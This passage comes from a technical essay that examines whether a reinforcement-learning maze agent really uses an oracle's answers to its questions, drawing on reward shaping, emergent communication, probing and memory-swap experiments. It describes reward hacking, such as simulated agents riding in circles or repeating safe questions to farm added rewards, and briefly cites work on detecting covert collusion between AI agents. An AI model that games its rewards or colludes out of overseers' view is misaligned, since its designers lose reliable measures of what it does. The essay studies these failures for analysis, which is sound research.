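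The claim about what is rewarded is secure, since it follows from the rules Murphy and colleagues published. The claim that the goal is always present is also secure, although "door" may be just as safe in training. The claim about learning is weaker, because the reward's influence depends on how the three terms balanced in practice.

Another possible explanation for the fixation is that the goal's direction is worth knowing. An agent that used every answer perfectly would also ask about it a great deal, so observing the fixation doesn't show that the question reward caused it, or that the agent ignored the answers.

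The test phase might have helped to settle this, because the agent kept learning there without the 0.2 reward for valid questions. Murphy and colleagues' pictures of its behaviour come from the test mazes, so the agent was still asking about the green goal after that reward had gone. The reward can't have been sustaining the habit by then, but it may have created it. A habit from training can last a long time if nothing discourages it, and without a baseline, successful episodes would keep reinforcing whatever the agent was already asking.

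The trend in the share of questions about the goal during testing would be more informative. If the share fell steadily once the 0.2 reward was gone, the reward had probably been keeping it high. If it held steady or rose over many episodes despite the entropy term, the answers were probably helping, though any single run could still be luck. Murphy and colleagues don't report the share at any point.

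A better experiment would test whether the agent asks about the goal because it is always present or because the answers are useful. Suppose every training maze also contained a blue ball that does nothing, and the vocabulary included "ball". Questions about the ball would earn exactly as much question reward as questions about the goal, but their answers wouldn't help the agent. If the agent asked about both equally often, the question reward would be the likely cause. If it strongly favored questions about the goal across many seeds, that preference would have to come from the return, and so from answers that had changed what the agent did. Murphy and colleagues propose mazes with no object in common, which would remove the safe question but wouldn't show why the agent had favored it.

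### When an added reward changes the best policy

Designers often add rewards like this one to guide an agent through a task whose real reward comes late. This practice, called reward shaping, can backfire. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016) describe a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gets 100 for reaching its destination. If it also gets 3 points for each move in the right direction, it can score more by riding in circles than by arriving. Klassen also quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal without punishing it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

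Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. Give every state $s$ of the environment a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and reward each move from $s$ to $s'$ by the change in potential, with $\gamma$ as the discount factor:

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of $T$ moves, the intermediate terms cancel:

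$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the added rewards total $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every route from the same start, so the best policy stays the best. A cyclist who circles back to the starting point loses on the way back whatever added reward the outward half earned. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other added reward may change the best policy, except one that only multiplies all the rewards by the same positive number.

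The question reward in the maze fails this condition. An agent that turns left four times ends up where it began, facing the same way. If it asks about the green goal before each turn, it earns 0.8 even though the potential hasn't changed.

Murphy and colleagues avoided the worst consequence by training the action policy on the task reward alone. If they had added the question reward to the task reward, an agent could have earned up to 16 by asking about the goal for all 80 steps, but less than 1 for reaching the goal. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same danger for a soccer-playing robot. If the robot is rewarded for reaching the ball, it can earn more by touching the ball repeatedly than by scoring.

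The question policy has no such protection. Suppose the agent already knows where the goal is, and the answer to a question about a blue door would save it two steps on average. By the formula above, two steps are worth about 0.034. The blue door is present in one maze out of six, so the question also earns an average of 0.008 from the question reward, for a total of 0.042. Asking about the goal again tells the agent nothing but earns 0.05. Training therefore favours the question about the goal, even though the question about the door would get the agent there sooner.

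The pull towards safe questions is strongest when the agent doesn't use the answers at all, because every question then leads to the same return on average and only the question reward distinguishes between them.

A reward that satisfied Ng and colleagues' condition could be given for new information. For example, the potential might be higher once the oracle has told the agent the goal's direction. Asking again would bring no further bonus, because the potential would already have risen. For the guarantee to hold, the state would have to include what the agent has been told as well as the layout of the maze. Even then, the agent would get the bonus for receiving an answer, whether or not it used the answer.

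The guarantee also applies only to the best policy, which training may never find. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based and ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot. The robot learned only marginally faster with potential-based shaping, but the results were much less sensitive to the size of the added rewards. Most work on robots still uses ordinary shaping.

### Charging for questions

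A designer can penalize every question instead of rewarding valid ones. In *Learning Through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) trained a program to answer a simulated teacher's questions about films. The program could ask the teacher one question before answering. It received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and -1 for a wrong one, minus a fixed penalty if it had asked a question. Li and colleagues varied this penalty between 0 and 2.

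This reward says when asking is worthwhile. If the program is right with probability $a$ without help and $b$ with it, asking pays only when

$$2(b - a) > \text{cost}$$

In one task, Li and colleagues removed the correct film from the program's database. In a version without reinforcement learning, the program got less than 1 per cent of answers right without asking the teacher and 88.5 per cent right with the teacher's help. At those rates, asking a question is worthwhile if the penalty for it is no more than about 1.75. Asking helps much less when the correct film is already in the database.

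The trained programs behaved roughly as this rule predicts. Programs with missing knowledge always asked when the penalty for asking was small, and asked less as it grew. Well-informed programs stopped asking at smaller penalties. In a task where the only difficulty was a misspelled question, the well-informed programs received the correct spelling and had no need to ask. As the badly informed programs stopped asking, their accuracy fell.

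If the penalty for asking is large enough, an agent will not ask even when it needs help. But a penalty also makes an agent's questions better evidence. Murphy and colleagues' maze has no penalty for asking, so we learn little from the fact that the agent asks. If a well-trained agent keeps asking despite a penalty, something about asking probably raises its reward, though not necessarily the answer. Li and colleagues trained separate networks for answering with and without help, so asking also switched the agent to a different network. In the task with the missing film, though, a better network alone could not have supplied the film, because it was not in the database.

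*DialFRED* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2022) penalised questions when training a simulated household robot to follow instructions such as "Move to the kitchen table and pick up the knife". One network, the questioner, asks where an object is, what it looks like or which way to turn, and another, the performer, carries out the task. The questioner received a reward of 1 for a completed task and lost 0.01 per step, 0.05 per question and 0.1 for a question the oracle could not answer. Unlike in the maze, a question about an irrelevant object brings a real penalty, and a valid question earns no reward in itself.

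With these rewards, the questioner asked 0.71 questions per task and the robot succeeded in 33.6 per cent of tasks in unfamiliar rooms. A performer trained on instructions alone succeeded in 18.3 per cent. Gao and colleagues then cut the penalties to 0.002 per question and 0.01 per invalid one, and let the questioner ask at every step instead of every fifth. It asked 21.39 questions per task, thirty times as many, but success rose by only 1.1 percentage points. Under the original penalties, asking that many questions would have cancelled out more than the whole reward for completing the task. The experiment shows that an agent can ask many questions with very little benefit when it is barely penalised for asking. It doesn't show how much the penalties and the timing each contributed, because Gao and colleagues changed both together.

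Gao and colleagues had first trained the questioner to imitate questions that people chose, so its questions may largely reflect habits it learned from them. People asked 0.66 questions per task, 72 per cent of them about an object's location. The trained questioner asked 0.71, 65 per cent of them about location. To test whether it could adapt, the researchers had the oracle withhold half of its answers about location. The share of location questions fell to 47 per cent, and the share of questions about direction rose from 21 to 38 per cent. A questioner acting only from habit would not have changed its questions. But Gao and colleagues don't say whether a withheld answer also triggered the penalty for invalid questions. If it did, the questioner may have been avoiding the penalty rather than responding to the loss of useful answers.

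Both studies also taught the agent to work with answers before rewarding it for asking. For the first half of the run, Li and colleagues trained only the part that gives the final answer, then trained both parts. Gao and colleagues trained the performer on every type of question and answer, then froze it while the questioner learned. A useful question could therefore improve the result as soon as the questioner began to learn. Murphy and colleagues instead trained the question policy and the action policy together in the maze.

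Two other approaches are to reward novelty, as Liu and colleagues do with their AFK agent, and to reward language-model agents for asking questions that prove useful or for citing evidence.

### Repetition without a question reward

Agents can end up asking repetitive questions even when they aren't rewarded for the questions themselves. In the game GuessWhat?!, a questioner asks yes-no questions to identify an object in a photograph. An oracle that knows the object answers them, and a guesser reads the dialogue and picks an object. *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems* (2017) trained a questioner with REINFORCE, the same basic method that Murphy and colleagues used for questions, and left the oracle and guesser networks unchanged.

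Zhu, Zhang and Metaxas (2017), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Object Grounding via Self-Talking*, instead trained all three networks together and rewarded them only when the guesser was right. The system succeeded 82.9 per cent of the time, compared with 60.3 per cent for the earlier system and 84.4 per cent for humans. But its questions deteriorated into strings such as "is it in front left front left front left?" People ranked the questions from five versions of the system from 1 (best) to 5, and this version averaged 4.98. A version in which only the questioner learned averaged 1.71 but succeeded 58.2 per cent of the time.

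Zhu and colleagues suspected that the guesser had learned to extract useful information from the questions despite their strangeness. They deleted questions that contained repeated phrases or nearly duplicated earlier questions before the guesser read them. The average rank improved to 3.53 and success fell only slightly, to 81.3 per cent, so the repetition had contributed little to the agents' success.

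The comparison with the maze has limits. Zhu and colleagues' oracle and guesser were also learning, so the three networks could develop a private code in which a repeated word carried information. Murphy and colleagues' oracle is a fixed program, so their agent gains nothing by giving "south" a new meaning.

Repetition does not require reinforcement learning either. *Overprotective Training Environments Fall Short at Testing Time*, a 2021 paper on the same game, found no question repeated word for word within any of about 108,000 human dialogues. About 10 per cent of the dialogues generated by one questioner network contained such a repeat. *The Interplay of Task Success and Dialogue Quality* (2021) explains that this network learned by imitating human dialogues, with no reward for winning, so its repeats must have come from flaws in the imitation.

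The agent's fixation in the maze is less likely to come from imitation. Murphy and colleagues first trained the question policy on every sentence the grammar allows. If each sentence appeared equally often, the agent started with no preference for "green goal" over "red door" and must have learned that preference in the mazes.

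## When the question and the next action do not match

Some, but not all, of the moves that Murphy and colleagues observed showed a question-action match, which means that an observer can see the next action as a sensible response to the question and its answer. Neither a match nor a mismatch reliably shows whether the agent uses the answers.

### Why a move may not fit the answer

Suppose the agent is facing north, asks "green goal is south?", receives "true" and turns left to face west. It may have ignored the answer. But if the only door is in the west wall, turning left is the right move whatever the oracle replies.

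The agent may also be partway through turning round. It can turn only 90 degrees at a time, so it needs two turns to go from facing north to facing south, and it has to ask another question between them. If that question is whether a red door is closed, the second turn follows an answer about a door. Neither turn appears to fit the dialogue, although together they are the right response to the first answer.

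The agent must ask a question even when the goal is two squares ahead in plain view. It may then ask about a door behind it and walk on toward the goal, and neither the question nor the move is wrong.

Mismatches also occur by chance, because the agent samples its moves. If it gives the sensible move a probability of 0.7 at every step, a route of 17 moves will contain about five that don't fit on average, and only about one such route in 430 will contain none. The agent may also have stored the answer for later, as Murphy and colleagues suspected.

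A single mismatch is therefore consistent with almost any explanation. It becomes informative when the right move is clear, depends on the answer, and can't be worked out from what the agent already sees and remembers. Even then, we would need the agent's action probabilities, or many repetitions, to tell whether it ignored the answer or happened to sample an unlikely move. An observer may not even know which moves fit the answer, because the published rules don't say whether a goal to the south-east counts as "south".

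### Why a match proves little

The maze determines both the oracle's truthful reply and the best route. An agent that finds good routes without using the reply will therefore often appear to follow it.

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, demonstrated the general problem with two agents in a T-shaped maze. A reward lay at the end of the left or right arm, and the floor was either grass or sand. One agent had trained only in mazes where the floor was sand when the reward was on the left and grass when it was on the right. The other had trained on every combination. While floor and reward were linked, both agents went left for a reward on the left more than 99 per cent of the time. When the experimenters varied the two independently, the agent trained on every combination still did so, but the other went left only 54 per cent of the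 time. It had been following the floor, which no one could have detected from its behaviour while floor and reward were linked.

In Murphy and colleagues' agent, the question and the move also have a common source. The question policy and the action policy use the same encoded view and memory, and training adjusts these shared parts for both jobs at once. A doorway to the south might make the agent more likely both to ask "green goal is south?" and to turn south. Whenever the goal did lie that way, the transcript would show a question, a confirming answer and a fitting move, even though the agent would have made the same move if the oracle had not answered.

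### Messages that predict actions and change nothing

Lowe and colleagues found that a common source of this kind can by itself make agents appear to communicate. Their two agents played matrix games, in which both players choose an action at the same time and a table gives each player's reward for every combination of choices. Before acting, the agents took turns sending each other one symbol, without penalty. Both could see both reward tables and both messages. Each agent had two actions and four symbols to choose from in the smallest games, and eight actions and ten symbols in the largest.

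When the reward tables stayed the same from round to round, the agents learned to manage without communicating. Lowe and colleagues then drew new random tables for every round, which made the other player harder to predict, and trained the agents with REINFORCE. The messages then began to indicate the sender's next action.

This was positive signalling, since the messages were statistically related to what their sender did. Positive listening would require some message $m$ to change the other agent's behaviour as well:

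$$\left\|\pi(o,\mathbf{0})-\pi(o,m)\right\|_\tau>0$$

Here $\pi$ is the listener's policy, $o$ is its observation, $\mathbf{0}$ is a blank message, and the distance compares the whole courses of behaviour that the listener would be expected to follow. One common measure of signalling is speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action:

$$SC=\sum_{a}\sum_{m}p(a,m)\,\ln\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

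The probabilities come from counting how often each message and action occur together over many games. The result is zero if knowing the message doesn't help predict the action. With two actions, it can't exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

In the two-action games, speaker consistency was 0.202. If both actions were equally common and every message equally reliable, someone reading the messages could have predicted the sender's action about 80 per cent of the time. Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents that each received a random symbol in place of the other's message. Speaker consistency was still 0.198, even though the messages could not affect anything.

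| | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real messages | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Random symbols delivered instead | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output never trained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The last two rows show where the pattern came from. In the standard design, one network processes the reward tables, and its final layer feeds two small output layers, one for the action and one for the message. To choose actions well, the network has to represent situations that call for different actions differently in its final layer. The message output uses that same layer, so its symbols vary with the action even if its own weights are random and never trained. When Lowe and colleagues gave messages and actions separate networks, speaker consistency almost disappeared. They found the same pattern in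 repeated games where the agents could remember the last five rounds.

To test whether agents responded to messages, they substituted every possible message in turn while keeping the game fixed, and calculated how much the other agent's action probabilities changed. This measure, which they call the causal influence of communication, averaged 1.408 in the two-action games, against a minimum of 1.386 when messages have no effect. It was within 2 per cent of the minimum in 89 per cent of those games, and in 99.9 per cent of games with eight actions. The published formula should give a minimum of zero, but the reported minimum equals $\ln 4$, the logarithm of the number of symbols. The program therefore seems to have added a constant, in which case only the excess of 0.022 measures influence. Consistent with this, agents earned an average of 1.43 per game with real messages and 1.42 with random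 ones.

The agents did not use the information in their opponent's messages. To find out why, Lowe and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to predict the opponent's action from what an agent received. The probes did about as well without the message as with it, because the reward tables already provided nearly all the information the message could add.

That part of the result doesn't apply to the maze, where the oracle knows about rooms the agent has never seen. The part about shared layers does apply, because the maze agent's two policies also share layers. So we should expect the agent's questions to predict its moves to some degree even if the replies had no effect. Lowe and colleagues suggest that this could happen in any design with shared layers, but they don't claim that it is common.

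Lowe and colleagues' work also shows that an overall correlation between replies and moves is not a reliable measure of listening. A maze agent might always ask whether the goal is south and use every reply perfectly. When the reply is "true", it turns right if it is facing east and left if it is facing west. Averaged over both situations, the reply does not predict which way the agent turns. Lowe and colleagues give an equivalent example with changing reward tables, and for this reason they calculate causal influence separately for each game.

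A quicker check is to inspect the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. If every weight applied to the oracle's code is zero, in both the action policy and the memory, the agent can't be using the replies. However, large weights don't prove that it is using them. In Lowe and colleagues' agents, the weights on the messages were about as large as those on the reward tables.

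### Rewarding a link between question and action

The addition that Murphy and colleagues tried and then dropped would have trained the agent to maximise the mutual information between its question and its next move, along with its rewards:

$$I(a_t;q_t)=H(a_t)-H(a_t\mid q_t)$$

$H(a_t)$ measures how unpredictable the next move is before we know the question, and $H(a_t\mid q_t)$ measures how unpredictable it remains once we do. The view and memory stay fixed throughout. The oracle's answer doesn't appear in the formula because the question and the maze together determine it, so Murphy and colleagues left it implicit. (When they write the entropies out in full, the signs are reversed. An agent trained on the printed version would weaken the link, but this is presumably a slip.)

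The difficult term is $H(a_t)$, because it requires the probability of each move averaged over all the questions the agent might have asked. To estimate it, they planned to sample questions from the question policy, send each to the oracle, run the action policy on each question with its answer, and combine the resulting probabilities. This proved too slow because, with 20 samples per move, an 80-move episode would need 1,600 questions, each written one word at a time.

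The proposal resembles speaker consistency, since both measure how much an agent's own words reveal about its next move. It improves on speaker consistency by holding the view and memory fixed, so two policies that merely react to the same scene don't raise its value. But the action policy receives the question directly, along with the reply, and the formula does not separate their effects.

An invented example shows how badly this can go wrong. An agent faces east, so south is to its right and north is to its left. The goal is out of sight, to the north or south. The agent asks about one of these two directions, chosen with equal probability, and then turns left or right. The table gives the probability of a right turn under two possible action policies.

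| Question and reply | Policy that ignores replies | Policy that uses replies |
|---|---|---|
| "green goal is south", true | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| "green goal is south", false | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "green goal is north", true | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "green goal is north", false | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The policy that ignores replies turns the agent towards whichever direction it asked about. Suppose the goal is to the south, so the oracle says "true" about south and "false" about north. This policy turns the agent right with probability 0.9 after one question and 0.1 after the other, which makes 0.5 overall. Then $H(a)$ is 0.693, $H(a\mid q)$ is 0.325, and the mutual information is 0.368. The policy that uses replies turns the agent right with probability 0.9 after either question, because both answers reveal that the goal is to the south. Knowing the question doesn't help us predict the turn, so the mutual information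 is zero.

Murphy and colleagues' extra term would therefore have rewarded the policy that ignores the oracle and given nothing to the one that heads for the goal. The two answers to a real question are less evenly informative. With four directions to choose from, "false" usually reveals less than "true", so an agent that uses the answers would show some link between its questions and its moves. The formula still couldn't distinguish that link from one produced by a habit of turning towards whatever the agent has just asked about.

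They hoped the extra term would make the agent's actions easier to explain from its questions, but it might have made the dialogues more misleading. Under the policy that ignores replies, half of the agent's turns fit the answers. If training also taught the agent to ask about the direction it already intended to go, nearly all of its turns would fit whenever its guess was right, even though the oracle would still have no influence.

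A better quantity holds the question fixed and varies the reply:

$$I(a;\eta\mid q,o,h)=\sum_{\eta}p(\eta)\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid o,h,q,\eta)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid o,h,q,\eta)}{\bar\pi(a)}$$

As before, $o$ is the view, $h$ the memory, $\eta$ the reply, and $q$ the question together with the state of the network that produced it. The experimenter chooses the weight $p(\eta)$ for each reply, and $\bar\pi(a)$ is the average probability of the move under those weights. With "true" and "false" weighted equally, the result is zero for the policy that ignores replies and 0.368 for the one that uses them, the reverse of the earlier scores. Computing it takes only four runs of the action policy per move, one for each possible reply, and no extra questions, so it would have avoided the problem that led Murphy and colleagues to abandon their version.

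The experimenter has to supply the replies by hand, because an honest oracle always gives the same answer to a given question within one maze. The measure also doesn't capture whether the agent's response is appropriate, so a policy that reliably turned the agent away from the goal would still score 0.368.

Lazaridou and Baroni describe work by Eccles and colleagues in 2019 that gave a speaker extra reward for informative messages and a listener extra reward for letting messages affect its behaviour. According to *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026), the listener's reward covered effects over several time steps, and a version limited to a single step brought no improvement. In the maze, an agent could earn such a reward by responding to the oracle in ways that don't help it reach the goal. Measuring the effect of messages only after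 training avoids this risk.

### When an answer takes effect later

All these measures cover only the next move. To find out whether a reply matters later, we have to run the rest of the episode twice from the same point, with a different reply each time. Déletang and colleagues describe a simulator built for such experiments. It can rewind an episode, change one thing, and continue with the same random seed, so any difference between the two runs must come from the change.

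Sharing the seed matters because random variation can easily hide a small effect. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (Zhang, Xiang and Chen, 2026) tested a two-armed robot whose control program draws random numbers when it chooses a movement. A different seed changed the planned joint positions by 0.067 radians on average, about nine times as much as a different memory did. In the maze, an experimenter would repeat the paired runs with many seeds and compare where the routes lead, such as which door the agent takes next.

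This test is harder to interpret for the maze agent because it asks a question before every move, often about the same goal. A true reply may therefore soon follow a false one. If changing one reply makes no difference, the agent may be ignoring all of them, or it may have recovered when it asked again. The experimenter could falsify every reply about the goal for the rest of the episode, which is close to the tests that replace all the answers. Alternatively, the experimenter could choose the next few questions so that the replies reveal nothing about the goal.

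Even if changing a reply alters the route several moves later, the agent may not have remembered the reply. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent without memory to solve a maze in which the floor at the start showed where the reward would be. The agent reached the correct end at least 97 per cent of the time by walking along the wall on the side of the reward, so that its position preserved the information. When the experimenters pushed it to the opposite wall partway along, it reached the correct end in 11 per cent of cases for one type of floor and less than 1 per cent for the other. An agent with a recurrent memory went back across after the same push and reached the correct end more than 99 per cent of the time.

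The maze agent could do the same by turning to face south when it learns that the goal is there and then walking forward, so that its direction stores the answer. To tell this apart from memory, an experimenter could turn the agent another way and see whether it turns back.

### Readable is not the same as used

If the agent does store a reply, we may be able to find it with the usual method, again a probe, trained here to recover the earlier reply from the agent's memory state. Cope and Schoots define a related measure, the rise in mutual information between an agent's memory and something it observed earlier. In the maze, the agent may see the goal after receiving the reply, and the probe could then recover the goal's direction from the memory of that view instead of from the reply. The experimenter can avoid this by changing the reply while keeping the maze the same.

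A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the agent may never act on it. Training doesn't necessarily make a recurrent network discard unused information, so a probe can detect information that has no effect on the agent's actions.

In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) tested this with recurrent agents that had to steer a growing string of 0s and 1s. The agent chose about half of the symbols, and the software chose the rest at random. In one task, the agent earned a reward only if the string ended in 1000. To do well, it had to track how much of that pattern was already in place. A probe could read this from the network 62 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the most common state. Yet the agent achieved only 41 per cent of the best possible success rate.

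In a similar task, where the string had to end in 101, Allchin edited the part of the network's activity that represented progress through the pattern and checked whether the agent's preferred symbol changed accordingly. He trained five copies of the agent, which differed only in their random seeds. Depending on the copy, the edit produced the predicted change in 4 to 47 per cent of cases, while random edits of the same size did so in 4 to 7 per cent. Three copies responded more to the real edit than to a random one, and two did not. The same design and training can therefore produce some agents that act on information readable from their activity and others that apparently don't. If we found the oracle's replies in the memory of one of Murphy and colleagues' seven trained agents, we would learn little about the other six.

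A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one. Allchin notes that low reward despite a readable state "does not by itself establish that the state goes unused". A failed edit doesn't establish this either, because the network may keep the information in more than one form and act on a form that the probe didn't find. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) gives an example from language-model agents that issue computer commands. Editing the directions from which a probe could read a file's state had almost no effect on the command, but editing a direction estimated from the command itself reproduced most of the effect of replacing all the activity at that point.

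*STAGE* (2026) reports a similar check on OpenVLA, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. The researchers inserted internal activity produced by an instruction with a different target into one layer. The resulting action shifted towards the action for the new target in only 37 of 100 cases. They warn that this doesn't prove the model ignores the information.

### Swapping memories

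Replacing an agent's whole memory avoids having to find the right part to edit. If the agent acts on what it has stored, giving it the memory from another episode should make it behave as if it were in that episode.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, studied an agent that searched a dark room for a hidden key and then a door, over many attempts. The agent kept an exact record of up to 32 recent steps and a compact summary of everything earlier. A probe could read the key's position from the summary. When the researchers replaced the summary with one from a different room, the agent tended to go to where that room's key had been on its next attempt.

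They also tried erasing the summary each time the agent would have updated it. On some tasks, the agent then did much worse than one trained without a summary from the start. The drop therefore overstated the information's value, because the agent had never learned to work without it. Lowe and colleagues similarly note that blanking out messages after training can make a network fail because the input is unfamiliar, even if the messages contained no useful information. Swapping in a summary from another room at least gives the agent a familiar kind of input.

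A transplanted memory can even help a different agent. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), blind agents learned to reach a given location in unfamiliar buildings. After one agent had finished a journey, the researchers copied its memory into a second blind agent and gave that agent the same journey. The second agent did far better than it would have without the transplant, and skipped detours the first had made.

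The experiments by Zhang and colleagues come closest to the puzzle in the maze. Their robots had to pick up a block and later return it to the tray it came from. By then both trays were empty, so the robot couldn't tell from the camera image which was correct. Partway through the task, the researchers replaced the robot's record of its own past with one from an episode in which the block came from the other tray. In all 48 trials with each of two control systems, the robot chose the tray from the substituted record. When the researchers rebuilt the robot's own record instead, it succeeded in 48 of 48 trials with one system and 47 of 48 with the other, so the replacement procedure itself did not cause the robot to choose the other tray.

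When the experimenters made the replacement early in the task, the robot's first movements didn't favour either tray, whichever record it had. But in all 24 trials with each kind of record, it later chose the tray that the record indicated. An observer who looked only at the next movement would have concluded that the robot was ignoring its memory. Murphy and colleagues favoured a delayed effect as the explanation for their agent's odd moves, and here the experimenters could confirm one.

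The same study shows why a change in behaviour isn't enough to establish that memory guides the intended choice. In another task, the robot had to swap two blocks using a spare tray. Zhang and colleagues prepared 24 pairs of situations in which the robot had the same current input and random seed but different memories, which called for different trays. The robot's movement changed in every pair, but it headed for the same tray under both memories. By the definition of answer use, memory mattered in all 24 pairs, even though it never changed the robot's choice of tray.

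A version of this experiment would settle Murphy and colleagues' question. An experimenter could start two copies of the agent in the same maze with the goal out of sight, let both ask "green goal is south?", and answer "true" to one and "false" to the other. For the next few steps, the experimenter would force both copies to make the same moves and ask the same uninformative questions, so their views would stay identical and only their memories could differ. If the copies took different routes once they were free to choose, the agent had stored the reply and used it. If swapping their memories also swapped their routes, and "true" reliably led to a route to the south, the delay would explain the mismatches. If the copies behaved alike in places where the goal's direction should decide the route, however long the experimenter waited, the agent was not using the stored answer there.

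## What happens when the answers are made random, blank or false

Murphy and colleagues trained their agents as usual with a truthful oracle, then tested them in the four-room mazes with a "confused" oracle that answered at random. This is an answer-replacement test, which swaps true answers for random, blank, shuffled or false ones and measures the effect. It can't link a particular answer to a particular move, but it captures delayed effects because the score depends on whole episodes.

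### The random oracle

The table gives average test rewards, with standard deviations over seven seeds.

| Agent | True answers | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 0.711 ± 0.135 | 0.565 ± 0.207 |
| FiLM variant | 0.504 ± 0.277 | 0.258 ± 0.331 |
| Baseline, which cannot ask | 0.202 ± 0.239 | (same) |

With true answers, the main agent led the baseline by 0.509. Random answers reduced that lead by 0.146, or about 29 per cent. At face value, this means that most of the agent's advantage in the larger mazes didn't depend on the oracle's answers there.

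The second agent in the table differs in how the dialogue enters the network. FiLM stands for feature-wise linear modulation, a technique from research on answering questions about images. An image-processing network contains many channels, each of which responds to some pattern in the view, such as an edge or a patch of colour. In the main agent, the current reply has no effect on these channels and joins their output only at the action policy. In the FiLM variant, a small layer takes in the question and answer and computes a scale $k_c$ and a shift $b_c$ for each channel $c$, which change the channel's activity $F_c$ to

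$$F'_c = k_c F_c + b_c$$

A scale of zero switches the channel off, and a large one amplifies it. After a reply about a door, for example, the network could amplify the channels that respond to doors. Murphy and colleagues added five image-processing blocks for this purpose and stopped sending the dialogue directly to the action policy.

The variant did worse than the main agent. With true answers it led the baseline by 0.302, and random answers removed 0.246 of that lead, or about 81 per cent. Murphy and colleagues suspect that their mazes are too visually simple for FiLM to help, and that the agents may find it easier to explore by looking than by asking. If so, that would also help explain why the main agent did so well with random answers.

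The FiLM variant's larger loss may not mean that it relied on the answers far more than the main agent did. In the main agent, a random reply corrupts only two of the many inputs to the action policy, whereas in the variant it can distort everything the agent sees. The larger loss could therefore come from damaged vision rather than missing information. The variant also had a learning rate of 0.0001, a fifth of the main agent's. Since both agents kept learning during the test, the variant probably adapted more slowly to the random answers.

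### Could the drops be chance?

Welch's t-test compares two averages without assuming that the scores are equally spread out. For the main agent it gives

$$t=\frac{0.711-0.565}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.135^2}{7}+\dfrac{0.207^2}{7}}}\approx 1.56$$

With about 10 degrees of freedom, a gap at least this large would arise about 15 per cent of the time even if random answers made no difference. For the FiLM variant, $t$ is about 1.51 and the probability is about 16 per cent. Neither drop is significant at the 5 per cent level. The average of the two drops comes close, with $t$ about 2.1, if the two sets of runs are independent. The difference between the drops is far from significant, with $t$ about 0.5, so we can't conclude that the FiLM variant depended more on the answers.

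The figure of 29 per cent is therefore very uncertain. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the main agent's drop runs from −0.06, which would mean random answers helped slightly, to 0.35, which would mean they removed about two-thirds of its lead.

The same test shows a clearer difference between the main agent under random answers and the baseline. The gap is 0.363 ($t$ is about 3.0), and chance would produce a gap this large only about 1 per cent of the time. So the evidence that this agent beats the baseline without useful answers is stronger than the evidence that the answers help it.

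These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the scores roughly follow a bell curve. The second assumption is doubtful, since the large spreads suggest that some seeds succeeded and others failed almost completely. The first would be wrong if the same seven trained agents faced both oracles, in which case the right test compares each agent with itself. If the agents' scores with true and random answers had a correlation of 0.8, the same averages would give a $t$ of about 3.0, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for the drop. We can't run this test because Murphy and colleagues don't publish the score for each seed. Without pairing, an experimenter would need about two dozen seeds per condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop of this size.

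Murphy and colleagues first interpret the drop as a sign that the agents take in the oracle's information "to some extent", but in their conclusion they write that the agent "successfully leverages" its ability to ask. Their results are weak evidence for the first claim and hardly any for the second.

### Gaining from a channel that carries no information

An agent that asks questions can outperform one that doesn't even if the replies are useless. The network that writes the questions adds parameters, inputs and a training signal. The updates that improve the questions also train the image-processing network and the memory, both of which the action policy also uses. These parts may therefore learn useful features of the maze sooner than they would in the baseline agent.

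The questions may also make the agent explore more. A baseline agent stuck facing a wall receives the same view at every step, and only its memory changes. The asking agent also receives a newly sampled question each time, which may prompt it to try something else. Reward comes only at the goal, so a few lucky successes early in the test can determine whether the agent learns. The baseline seems to have failed almost completely on several seeds, and more varied behaviour might have prevented some of those failures.

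True answers may also have helped the main agent learn during training, which the random-oracle test doesn't measure. The agent had a truthful oracle throughout its training in the two-room mazes. If the answers helped it reach the goal more reliably there, it had more chances to learn how to open doors and cross rooms, and it would keep those skills after the oracle became useless. Its training scores varied between seeds only about a tenth as much as the baseline's, which fits this idea. The 71 per cent of the lead that survived could therefore include benefits that originally came from the answers.

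Lowe and colleagues treat a higher reward after a communication channel is added as sufficient evidence that agents are communicating. The maze results show that this inference depends heavily on keeping everything else the same, since a large gain remained when the replies carried no information.

### Two confounds that work in opposite directions

Random replies remove information, but they may also be unlike anything the agent received in training. Murphy and colleagues don't say how they generated the random replies. If they chose among the four codes with equal probability, half of the replies to "green goal is south" would be "undefined" or "syntax error", which a truthful oracle never gives to that question. If they chose only between "true" and "false", the agent would receive "true" half the time, probably more often than in training, because there were four directions to ask about.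 Either way, the replies would also contradict each other from one step to the next. A drop in reward may therefore reflect only the unfamiliar input, as Lowe and colleagues warned about blanked-out messages, so it doesn't prove that the content was useful.

If the agent keeps learning during the test, it could gradually give the random replies less weight. Its average score over the test would then understate how much it depended on the answers at the start.

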